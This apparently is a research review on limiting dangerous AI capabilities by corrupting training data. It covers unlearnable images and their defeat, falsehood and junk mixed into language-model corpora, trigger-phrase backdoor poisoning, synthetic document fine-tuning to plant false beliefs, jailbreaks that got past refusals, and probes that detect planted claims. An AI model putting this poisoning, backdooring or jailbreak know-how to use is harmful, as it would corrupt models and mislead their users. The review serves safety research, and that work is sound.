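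Another version of the dataset adds the same pattern to every image in a class. A network trained on these images learns to recognise the pattern instead of the animal, so it fails on ordinary photographs without the pattern. This is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but nowhere else.

The accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, fell from 95% to 20% on CIFAR-10 when each image had its own pattern, and to 16% when all images in a class shared one, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, shared patterns reduced accuracy from 77% to 3%.

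Later work found that the patterns don't have to be elaborate. According to *Availability attacks create shortcuts*, the patterns from several such methods are almost linearly separable, so a very simple classifier can sort them by label. Artificial patterns with this property worked just as well and took seconds to generate for ImageNet, instead of dozens of hours. Linear separability isn't essential, though. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) describe one effective method whose patterns a linear classifier could sort correctly only 40% of the time.

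Two of Huang and colleagues' experiments come close to a capability cap. In one, they altered only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10. When they added the same pattern to every bird picture, the network misclassified almost every bird, but the other nine classes were hardly affected. In the other, they altered the photographs of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575 people's faces. The network recognised those 50 people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) lowered the 16% figure to 8% with a different kind of alteration.

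But the network could still compare two photographs and judge fairly well whether they showed the same protected person, because it had learned from the other 10,525 people how faces differ. Someone with one clean, named photograph of a protected person could use that ability to find the person in new pictures. Similarly, a language model that has learned ordinary biology might need little more than the missing facts to gain the capability that the corruption was meant to block.

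### How to undo the alteration

The simplest remedy is to include some clean data. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of the CIFAR-10 images unaltered, accuracy rose to about 87%, and with 60% unaltered it was 93%. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84%, so the altered images added little but didn't stop the network from learning from the clean ones.

A trainer without clean data can use *adversarial training*. At each step, the trainer looks for small changes to the images that raise the network's loss, and trains the network on the changed images. Because such changes can erase or imitate faint patterns, the network learns not to rely on them and has to use the animal's shape instead. This brought accuracy on Huang and colleagues' images back to 85%. When they made their patterns three times as strong, accuracy still reached 79%.

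*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced patterns that keep the loss low even under adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could still train models to learn from these images by changing some training settings. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that patterns of this kind work only if the changes made in adversarial training are less than half as large as the patterns. The method in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) held adversarial training to 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original images. A model that gets three-quarters of its answers right in a hazardous domain isn't capped. The paper calls its resulting model largely unusable, which may be true for a company selling image recognition.

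Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, but methods that need far less also work. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) converted the pictures to greyscale or compressed them as JPEGs before training. Compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, and many of the corrupting patterns consist of such detail. Across 12 ways of making images unlearnable, this approach restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to an average of 82%.

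Pretraining also weakens the protection. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered by Huang and colleagues' method. The network reached 16% accuracy when trained from scratch and 62% when first trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 84% on clean images. The pretrained network already had features useful for recognising animals and vehicles, so it depended less on the added patterns. When they replaced its pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the protection came back.

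Li, Xu and colleagues then designed patterns to defeat pretrained networks by tying each pattern to a wrong class. Accuracy dropped to 14% and stayed below 30% under all but the most extreme JPEG compression, which raised it to 68%. The protection also worked on several other network designs. Corruption designed to resist a known remedy can therefore sometimes keep working, at least until someone finds another remedy. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) describes a series of such protections and remedies since 2021.

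A network can also learn useful features and still score poorly on a test. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on unlearnable images, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean pictures. For one method, this raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 36% for a network whose frozen layers were random. For Huang and colleagues' class-wise patterns, accuracy reached only 34%, so those patterns had prevented useful learning. An attacker with 5,000 clean pictures might do as well by training a new network on them, but the experiment suggests that developers should not test a cap only by asking the model questions.

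### Corrupted once, attacked later

Fawkes and LowKey alter people's photographs before they post them online, and are meant to make a facial recognition system trained on those photographs fail to recognise the same people in ordinary pictures. Fawkes alone had more than 500,000 downloads. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied both tools and argued that whoever trains on the altered photographs has the advantage of acting second. Once a company has copied a photograph, the person who posted it can't change the alteration, but the company can still choose its training method.

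A company that knows about Fawkes and LowKey can adapt to them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran both tools on public photographs of other people and trained a recognition model to treat the altered and original versions as the same face. Before this training, the model failed on 55–77% of pictures of protected users, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, it did no worse on protected users than on anyone else. They also trained a detector that recognised altered pictures with 99.8% precision, so a company could discard those pictures and keep any clean ones.

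A company can defeat these tools without knowing about them, by waiting for a newer recognition model. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and it didn't fool MagFace, a model available by March 2021. An updated Fawkes made one older model fail every time, but it too failed against MagFace. The update also gave little protection to people who had used the original version. When half of a person's photographs had the old alteration and half had the new one, the older model's error rate was only 6%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because each alteration has to work against every future model, while a future model only has to cope with old alterations.

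They add that even a perfect alteration would come too late for most people, who already have unaltered photographs online. In their tests, a single unaltered photograph greatly weakened the protection.

### When the corrupter owns the whole corpus

A developer who corrupts its own corpus is better placed than a Fawkes user. The facial recognition company has the altered photographs, which still show the face, and it can retrain on them whenever a better method appears. Someone who downloads a capped model has the weights but not the corpus. Even with the corpus, they could not recover 180 °C by cleaning pages on which the developer had replaced it with 120 °C. Adversarial training and JPEG compression work on the photographs because the true content is still there, so they have no obvious counterpart here, except where the developer missed pages with the true content.

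The developer can also test its cap before release, while Fawkes users never learn whether their alteration worked.

This advantage ends when the developer releases the weights. The developer can't change the cap in copies that others already have, and attackers can try fine-tuning or analysis methods that didn't exist when the developer tested it. The argument about timing applies mainly to open-weight models, because a developer can still change a hosted one.

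The argument about clean pictures applies to both. Accurate virology was in print long before anyone proposed corrupting it, just as most people's faces were online before Fawkes. One clean photograph can be enough for facial recognition because the system matches a face to the closest of its stored pictures. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a correct page pasted into the prompt. Restoring a whole field to the model's weights would take much more clean data, perhaps more after falsification than after deletion.

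Huang and colleagues' network did slightly better when trained on clean and altered images together than on the clean images alone, so it needed no extra clean images to make up for the altered ones. If text worked the same way, falsifying the dangerous pages rather than deleting them would not increase the amount of accurate text an attacker needed. But that network saw both kinds of image from the start, while a capped model would learn the falsehood first and get the attacker's corrections later. The established falsehood might slow the correction down, though the model's accurate knowledge of neighbouring subjects might speed it up, much as pretraining on ordinary photographs helped networks learn despite the patterns.

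## What do language models learn when false text is mixed with true text?

A language model can learn both the true and false versions of a fact if they appear in different kinds of text, because its predictions can depend on the kind of text. This differs from an image classifier, which has to give each picture one label, so a wrong label competes directly with the right one. Suppose a corpus contains falsified sponge cake recipes that give an oven temperature of 120 °C and unaltered oven manuals that give 180 °C for cakes. The model's loss is lowest if it predicts 120 in text that looks like a sponge recipe and 180 in text that looks like a manual. Training doesn't force the two predictions to agree. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses the term *intra-memory knowledge conflict* for contradictory facts stored in one model, and reports locating such conflicts inside four models of different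 sizes.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, on 1,800 documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. Afterwards, the model favoured the false location on all 12 of their test questions about the spleen's position. But it still correctly answered both questions about the spleen's location in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

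A smaller model was trained on the claim that Berlin is the capital of Chile. When asked only for the currency used in Chile's capital, it answered with the Chilean peso, but when told to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. The peso answer may not have depended on the capital, since a model can link Chile to the peso directly. A model trained on a falsehood can still answer a related question correctly if it knows the answer in a way that doesn't involve the false claim.

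### When true and false versions are equally common

If models had a built-in preference for the truth, a developer would need more false text than true text to overcome it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and small models learned from these texts alone. Krestnikov then calculated

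share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a solution, and the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have written. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0%. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the share was 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The model therefore modestly favored correct solutions over random errors, but not over consistently false ones. Smaller models showed no preference in either case. The exception was a kind of false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. With that rule, the correct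 solutions got 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

Splitting a falsehood into several versions weakens it, even if the total amount of false text stays the same. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, a very small model learned from a mix of correct solutions and wrong ones that followed either one false rule or two. About 48% of the solutions were correct in both cases. The model gave the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one in 47% of comparisons with one false rule, but in 79% with two, because each false version then received only about half of the probability that went to false solutions. Splitting the cat photographs' wrong labels between "dog" and "deer" had the same effect.

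### Counting statements for and against

Tian and Rizoiu trained language models on text that included 465 true statements of each country's capital. For 11 countries, they added varying numbers of false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen models favoured the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000, they favoured it every time. The models seem to have mostly favoured whichever capital the text stated more often.

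The balance of true and false text seems to matter separately for each fact. In a run with a different corpus, Tian and Rizoiu spread 999 false statements across all the target countries, about 90 for each. Neither model answered any of the 55 prompts with a false capital, although the probability of such an answer rose.

Recent text also affects a model's answers more than older text. The Qwen models had already learned the true capitals in pretraining, probably from far more than 465 statements. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, think it plausible that one pass through Common Crawl presents the capital of the United States a million times. Yet a thousand false sentences per country, each repeated three times, switched the models' direct answers from the true capitals to the false ones. When the new text contained no true statements about the target countries, 128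 presentations of each false capital had the same effect on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A developer could use this by adding falsehoods late in training, but an attacker who fine-tunes the released model would be adding text even later.

### Winning the direct question

The false statements reversed the models' direct answers but did much less damage to their ability to use the fact. Tian and Rizoiu tested that ability with a guessing game that never appeared in training. A board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. The table compares models trained on 1,000 extra statements per country, either true or false.

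| Model | Direct comparisons won by the false capital | Game accuracy after true statements | Game accuracy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B favoured the wrong capital in nearly every direct comparison but still picked the right one in 96% of games. A developer who tested this cap only with direct questions would have thought it almost perfect. The false statements used only five sentence templates, so the models may have learned little more than how to complete those sentences. Documents that support one false belief in many different ways might affect more of a model's behaviour.

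Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it picked the false capital only 10 points more often, so the false capitals don't explain most of its loss either. Many of the extra errors were other cities.

In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair the damage by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on true statements, after false ones had completely replaced them in its earlier training. Its direct answers recovered to at least 96% correct, but its average game accuracy fell to 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had never trained on the false statements still had an average game accuracy of 88.4% after the same training on true ones.

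The correction seems to have broken the model's ability to play the game, rather than exposed a lasting falsehood of the kind a developer would want. The poisoned model scored between 81% and 94% before the correction, but afterwards its yes-or-no answers were close to random, even on questions where believing the false capital made no difference. The result also comes from only three runs of one small model. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models still won 83% of games.

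Their other case study used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on 100 passages containing the false claim, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. These models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, and others gave 13 or 133.

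The models therefore retained the story better than the figure. A model trained on falsified recipes might likewise retain the claim that hot ovens ruin sponge cakes but not the temperature of 120 °C. When Tian and Rizoiu put the correct legal categories in the prompt, however, none of the models' 12 answers repeated the claim about arson arrests. This counts against Rodriguez's hope that planted falsehoods would persist even when users add accurate information.

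### How much the source matters

Text often carries signs of its source, and a model can learn that some signs go with more reliable statements. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on made-up names for famous people. A typical sentence defined "xyz" as Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers described what xyz had done. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for definitions that agreed with the questions and answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

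In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new names, with no questions to show which definitions were right. It then answered questions about these names better when their definitions carried the reliable string, because it had learned to absorb more from text with that string. In a variant where the strings were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether a definition agreed with the other evidence.

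The data was artificial, and the effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. On one test, definitions with a completely new string did better than those with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

If the effect carries over to ordinary pretraining, a developer should avoid giving falsified pages a recognisable style. The rest of the corpus would contradict pages in that style, and the model could learn to discount them. A falsehood in an otherwise accurate textbook would be harder to discount.

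Newer studies have looked at how models handle conflicting sources within a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models and found that they favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found no model that consistently favoured the reliable source when two sources contradicted each other, though reasoning models did better than others. Neither study tested whether credibility and repetition have the same effects in training data.

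### Crowding out facts with junk

A developer could also try to add so much useless text to the corpus that the model stores little of the dangerous material. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts models can store by training them on invented biographies that included details such as birthdays and employers. Models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, while GPT-2 models stored about one bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times.

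They then added junk text until it made up seven of every eight training tokens. The loss depended heavily on how often the useful facts appeared.

| Appearances of each useful fact, with junk | Knowledge stored, relative to 100 appearances without junk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 300 | 33% |
| 600 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 77% |

In the first row, a model with 100 million parameters goes from storing about 100 million bits to storing 5 million. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage raised this to about 50 million. The token works like a website's name at the top of its pages, and the model learned on its own that the text after it was worth storing.

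Junk is therefore an imprecise way to cap dangerous capabilities, because it reduces a model's knowledge of all rare facts, including harmless ones. In this experiment, it also took up most of the training. It would least affect the model's knowledge of dangerous facts that appear often. Scientific papers also tend to name their journals, which might help a model distinguish them from junk, as the special token did.

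### How little it takes to add a behaviour

Poisoning experiments can make corruption look far easier than this. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation, and the model became more likely to produce medical errors. According to their article, as quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, generated for $5, increased harmful content by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this increase was in answers to adversarial prompts.

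TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at this dose, so Tangermann's headline is too strong in describing the whole model as "compromised". The poisoned models also matched clean ones on five medical benchmarks. A hospital should worry that its usual tests missed the problem. The same result means that the poison left most of the medical knowledge in place, which wouldn't satisfy a developer who wants a model to be ignorant of medicine. Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu found that training Qwen3.5-9B on a false capital lowered its MMLU score by only 0.3 points more than training it on the true one.

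Backdoors have worked with the smallest doses of corrupted text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the 250-document experiment described earlier. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it. A hundred documents were too few to have this effect, but 250 were enough. For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text.

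A simple calculation suggests why the larger models didn't need more poisoned documents. Let F be the number of false statements about something and T the number of true ones. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the false version a probability of

F / (F + T).

For an invented trigger phrase, T is zero, so the fraction is 1 however much other text the corpus contains. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern. For a well-known fact, T grows with the corpus. Souly and colleagues' largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as their smallest, so a developer who wanted false statements about a well-known fact to outnumber true ones would need about 20 times as many false statements for the larger corpus.

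Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that they do. In models pretrained on 100 billion tokens, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens, or one million, was enough to create a backdoor that made the models output gibberish. Poisoning 0.1% wasn't enough to teach the models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, because they never learned to write coherent replies to such requests.

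Zhang and colleagues also used 0.1% of the tokens to bias models on 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts, such as whether Texas is larger than California. This shifted the models towards the chosen answers, and the shift survived later training as a chatbot. The researchers used about a million tokens per comparison, as many as for the entire gibberish backdoor. They didn't test smaller doses for the comparisons, so fewer tokens might have worked.

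### Outweighing a whole field

To keep a model from learning a field, a developer needs false text to prevail over true text on every important fact in it. Alber and colleagues' data gives a rough idea of how much false text that would take. TechSpot reports that their corpus contained over 14 million references to the 60 medical topics they studied. Their false articles averaged 500 tokens, so one article for each reference would take about seven billion tokens. That is 7% of the training data and 7,000 times the widely reported dose of one million tokens. This estimate is probably too high, because many references mention a topic without stating a fact the developer would want to hide.

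A hazardous domain is much narrower than medicine. If it made up 0.1% of the 500 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining, a developer would need 500 million false tokens to match it token for token. That is about 1,200 times as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained, but a developer could produce them with a text generator.

If a filter first removed 99% of the domain's text, five million false tokens would equal the amount left. Falsification, like random errors, is therefore more practical as a supplement to filtering than as a replacement for it.

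Matching the true tokens with an equal number of false ones isn't enough. The false statements have to cover the right facts, because any fact the developer overlooks keeps its true version. They also have to agree with each other. Text outside the domain can still support the true answer, as muffin recipes do for sponge cakes. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, false capitals outnumbered true ones by more than two to one in the new training text, but most of the models still won most of their games.

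## Can false facts be planted deeply enough to replace true ones?

Tian and Rizoiu stated their false capitals in only five sentence templates, which may be why most of their models could still use the true ones. *Synthetic document training* is more thorough. One language model writes thousands of varied documents that assert a chosen claim, and another model trains on them. Researchers call this *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF) when they do it after pretraining.

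*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes how to plant a claim this way and check whether it worked. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, say a model believes a claim if it acts as though the claim is true in many different contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in a deeper sense.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

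One of their false claims happens to be about cakes. It says to bake them at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of 350 °F (177 °C) and to use frozen butter. The procedure for planting a claim has six steps:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, with background and supporting reasons.
2. Extract a list of key facts from the description.
3. For each key fact, have a language model suggest types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles.
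4. Have it turn each type into specific ideas, and write several documents for each idea.
5. Have it criticise and rewrite every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.
6. Fine-tune the target model on the results, usually about 40,000 documents, as if they were more pretraining text.

The rewriting in step 5 helped only modestly, according to a correction Wang and colleagues added in June 2025. They had first reported that it made a drastic difference, but because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never seen the description, so some drafts contradicted it. Fixing the bug did not change the other results.

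The bug had shown how much contradictions weaken a planted claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by improving a set of poor documents in different ways. Making the documents more consistent with the description, or more direct in asserting the claim, strengthened the belief far more than making them realistic. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known experts, invented ones or none. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models learn more from reliable-looking sources may therefore matter little here.

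Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents, keeping the total at 40,000 documents. Using more prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how often the model used the false claim in tasks that depended on it indirectly.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Models typically began to favor the false claim over the true one at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. If a hazardous domain had 1,000 important facts and each needed its own 40,000 documents, the developer would pay $80,000 for 20 billion tokens, which is 4% of the text O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining. Documents that covered several facts at once would lower the cost.

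### Four tests that disagree

Wang and colleagues test for belief in four ways.

| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as belief |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answer a question with four options, which may not include the truth | Picking the planted answer |
| Choice | Pick between the true answer and the planted one | Picking the planted answer |
| Open question | Answer in its own words | An answer that fits the planted claim |
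| Comparison | Read full descriptions of both versions and reason about which is more likely | Deciding for the planted version |

The tests can give different results for the same model. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance between two objects reduces the force to a quarter. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that gave an inverse-cube law instead, under which the force would fall to an eighth. When they gave the model a physics problem, it used the inverse-cube law. When they showed it both versions and asked which was more likely, it chose the inverse-square law.

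This is probably because the physics problem resembled the false documents, while the comparison drew on other things the model had learned about gravity. The documents had little effect on what it had learned about orbits, for instance.

The comparison test matters most for a capability cap, because an attacker who has collected several candidate answers, some of them true, can ask the model to choose between them. A model that fails the test can help this attacker even if it never produces the true answer by itself. Wang and colleagues found that scores on this test fell steadily as the planted claims became less plausible.

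Passing all four tests doesn't prove much either, because a model can pass them by following an instruction to pretend. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a partial replication with a false claim about honey spoiling. An unmodified model scored 100% on all four tests when it was told to pretend that the claim was true.

Slocum and colleagues looked for situations in which a model pretending to believe a false claim would behave differently from one that believed it. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, pretending models often dropped the claim. SDF models kept to it much more often, at least when it was fairly plausible. Telling a pretending model to scrutinise its reasoning also weakened its adherence to the claim in their tests, but the Alignment Forum post reports scores near 100% even with similar instructions.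 The two sources used different claims, which might explain the disagreement.

### Which claims hold under pressure

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Holds |
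| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Holds |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly holds |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often fails |

To test the planted claim under pressure, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

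In one case, the documents said that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 constitutional amendment removing abortion protections, when they had rejected it. The trained model used details from the documents to defend the false result throughout the debate. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

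The planted claims also affected reasoning about indirectly related questions. Slocum and colleagues asked the cake model to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out, and its estimate assumed an oven temperature of 450 °F. AlphaEdit, a method that directly rewrites single associations in a model's weights, rarely had such effects. Claims placed in the prompt also affected this kind of reasoning, but models often abandoned them when challenged.

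A developer can partly predict which false claims will hold by measuring, before training, how much probability the model gives the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. For most tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims. SDF therefore works best where the model has little knowledge that conflicts with the claim. Falsehoods about laboratory science would probably behave like the claim about Roman concrete if the developer chose plausible errors, and more like the one about gravity if the errors conflicted with basic biology.

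Correct information in the prompt weakens even well-planted false beliefs. When Wang and colleagues put the true description in the prompt, models switched to the true answer on the choice test, but their answers to open questions changed much less. Slocum and colleagues had a simulated web search return the true description, and belief in the planted claims fell substantially. A search result with the false description had a similar effect on the unmodified model, so the models seem to follow authoritative text whether or not it is true. This is still a problem for developers, because an attacker can get more correct answers by pasting in a correct page.

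### Documents that admit they are false

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. Neither notice had much effect on how well the models learned plausible claims, though both weakened belief in the obvious errors. When asked directly, the models easily identified such documents as untrustworthy, but they still learned the claims.

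In one experiment, models were trained on conversations in which they were told that certain claims were false but that they must act as if the claims were true. When the researchers removed these instructions after training, the models no longer asserted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed how the models play a role rather than how they normally answer.

A developer could thus openly label its false documents as false and lose little of their effect, which may matter in the dispute over deceiving models. But labels may be just as ineffective at keeping a model from learning text the developer wants it to ignore. If a corpus contains an accurate page about a hazardous domain, a warning at the top that the page is false probably won't stop the model from learning its content.

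### False answers after a jailbreak

Wang and colleagues tried SDF as a safeguard by planting false information about four dangerous topics in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like the original model, the trained model at first refused to help with these topics. When the researchers used a jailbreak that fills the prompt with 400 examples of a model complying with requests, the trained model complied, but it almost always gave the false information instead of what it had learned before.

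They also ran an automated search for text that would get past the refusals. After 250 steps, the search had failed against the original model but succeeded against the fine-tuned one, which gave the false information every time. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the refusals a little, as the model's score on HarmBench, a test of how well models resist harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Its general abilities stayed roughly the same, and its college chemistry score did not fall for the two topics they checked.

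This supports Rodriguez's claim that planted falsehoods persist through jailbreaks. It provides much less evidence about his claim that they persist when an attacker adds correct data. The researchers recorded which version the model gave, but the gravity example shows that a model can give the false version and still recognise the true one.

The largest gap is fine-tuning on correct text about the dangerous topic, which an attacker would do but Wang and colleagues did not try. They did fine-tune some SDF models on mathematical reasoning, and the planted beliefs did not weaken. Tian and Rizoiu's results with capitals suggest that fine-tuning on correct text could quickly restore the correct direct answers, and Wang and colleagues note that many unlearning methods fail after a small amount of fine-tuning.

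They also didn't test whether a model with tools, such as web search, could still help with the dangerous topics. Slocum and colleagues' simulated searches suggest that it could. It is also unknown whether users could expose the false answers by cross-checking them, and whether the false information makes the model less reliable on related harmless subjects. Cross-checking may not be difficult, since the false instructions in one published example call mostly for ordinary kitchen ingredients, and many users would notice that something was wrong.

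### Setting a false belief in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every set of false facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever fact appears in a special field of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on documents about many false facts, and put each document's fact in the field before the document. They then put new facts in the field and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as their source.

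On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. In indirect reasoning, the model used most kinds of false fact nearly as often as a model trained by SDF on that fact. It abandoned the false fact more often than the SDF-trained model did when a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted it. But it kept most of its ability to tell real places and substances from invented ones, an ability that ordinary SDF had damaged.

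Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. Their method, the Jacobian lens, translates the model's intermediate calculations into words it might be about to produce. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "incorrect" often appeared. In the trained model, these words appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. This is better evidence than the model's answers alone, because a model can learn to go along with a claim without saying where it came from.

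A capability cap that relies on a belief specified in the prompt is easy to undo, though. The researchers chose a training setup that left the model's answers unchanged when the field was empty, so anyone who runs an open-weight copy can restore the true answers by leaving the field blank. A company that hosts its model could fill the field where users can't see it and leave it empty for trusted researchers. But Sutradhar and Roger regard the method as a research tool and don't recommend it for deployed models.

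### Finding what the developer planted

An attacker who knows which of a model's claims are false can ignore them and may be able to work out the truth. Slocum and colleagues could often identify the planted claim just by asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs. This probably worked because the synthetic documents used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web text does.

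SDF models also mentioned the planted subject in answers to distantly related questions. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced this. Adding a marker to the start of every synthetic document reduced it further, because the model learned to mention the subject mainly when the marker was present.

Someone with both the original and the fine-tuned model can compare their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference reveals what the fine-tuning was about. It examined several models, including one trained on the false baking tips. Using fewer documents or adding unrelated text weakened these traces. If a developer mixed the false documents into pretraining, others would have no earlier version to compare with unless the developer had released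 one too.

A *truth probe* needs only the fine-tuned model. Researchers collect its activations for statements they know to be true or false and calculate

d = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements).

The probe then classifies a new statement as true if its activation points far enough in the direction d. Wang and colleagues built such a probe from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. It also worked on simple statements about cities and numbers, with an average accuracy of 95%. But it classified many planted falsehoods as true and the corresponding true statements as false. By this measure, SDF had changed how the model internally represented these statements, as well as its answers.

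Slocum and colleagues then made the probe's task easier by including planted claims in its training examples. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

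The falsehoods that went undetected were therefore about news, which has few connections to the rest of a model's knowledge. The technical errors and the obvious ones were detected, and these are more like what a developer would plant in a hazardous domain.

Detecting a false claim with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may rely on some other difference between the statements. Slocum and colleagues also planted true facts so that the probe couldn't just rely on signs of synthetic documents. An attacker could use those signs, because every planted claim is false in a model where the developer planted only falsehoods. When the researchers left the planted true facts out of the probe's training, it detected falsehoods about earlier events more easily. A developer could make such detection harder by also training the model on accurate synthetic documents.

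### Half the facts for training, half for testing

Fabien Roger, who worked on both Wang and colleagues' study and the prompt experiments, proposed a stricter test. Researchers would plant 100 false facts in a model, then fine-tune it to tell the true version from the planted one for 50 of them. They would then check whether the model can do the same for the other 50.

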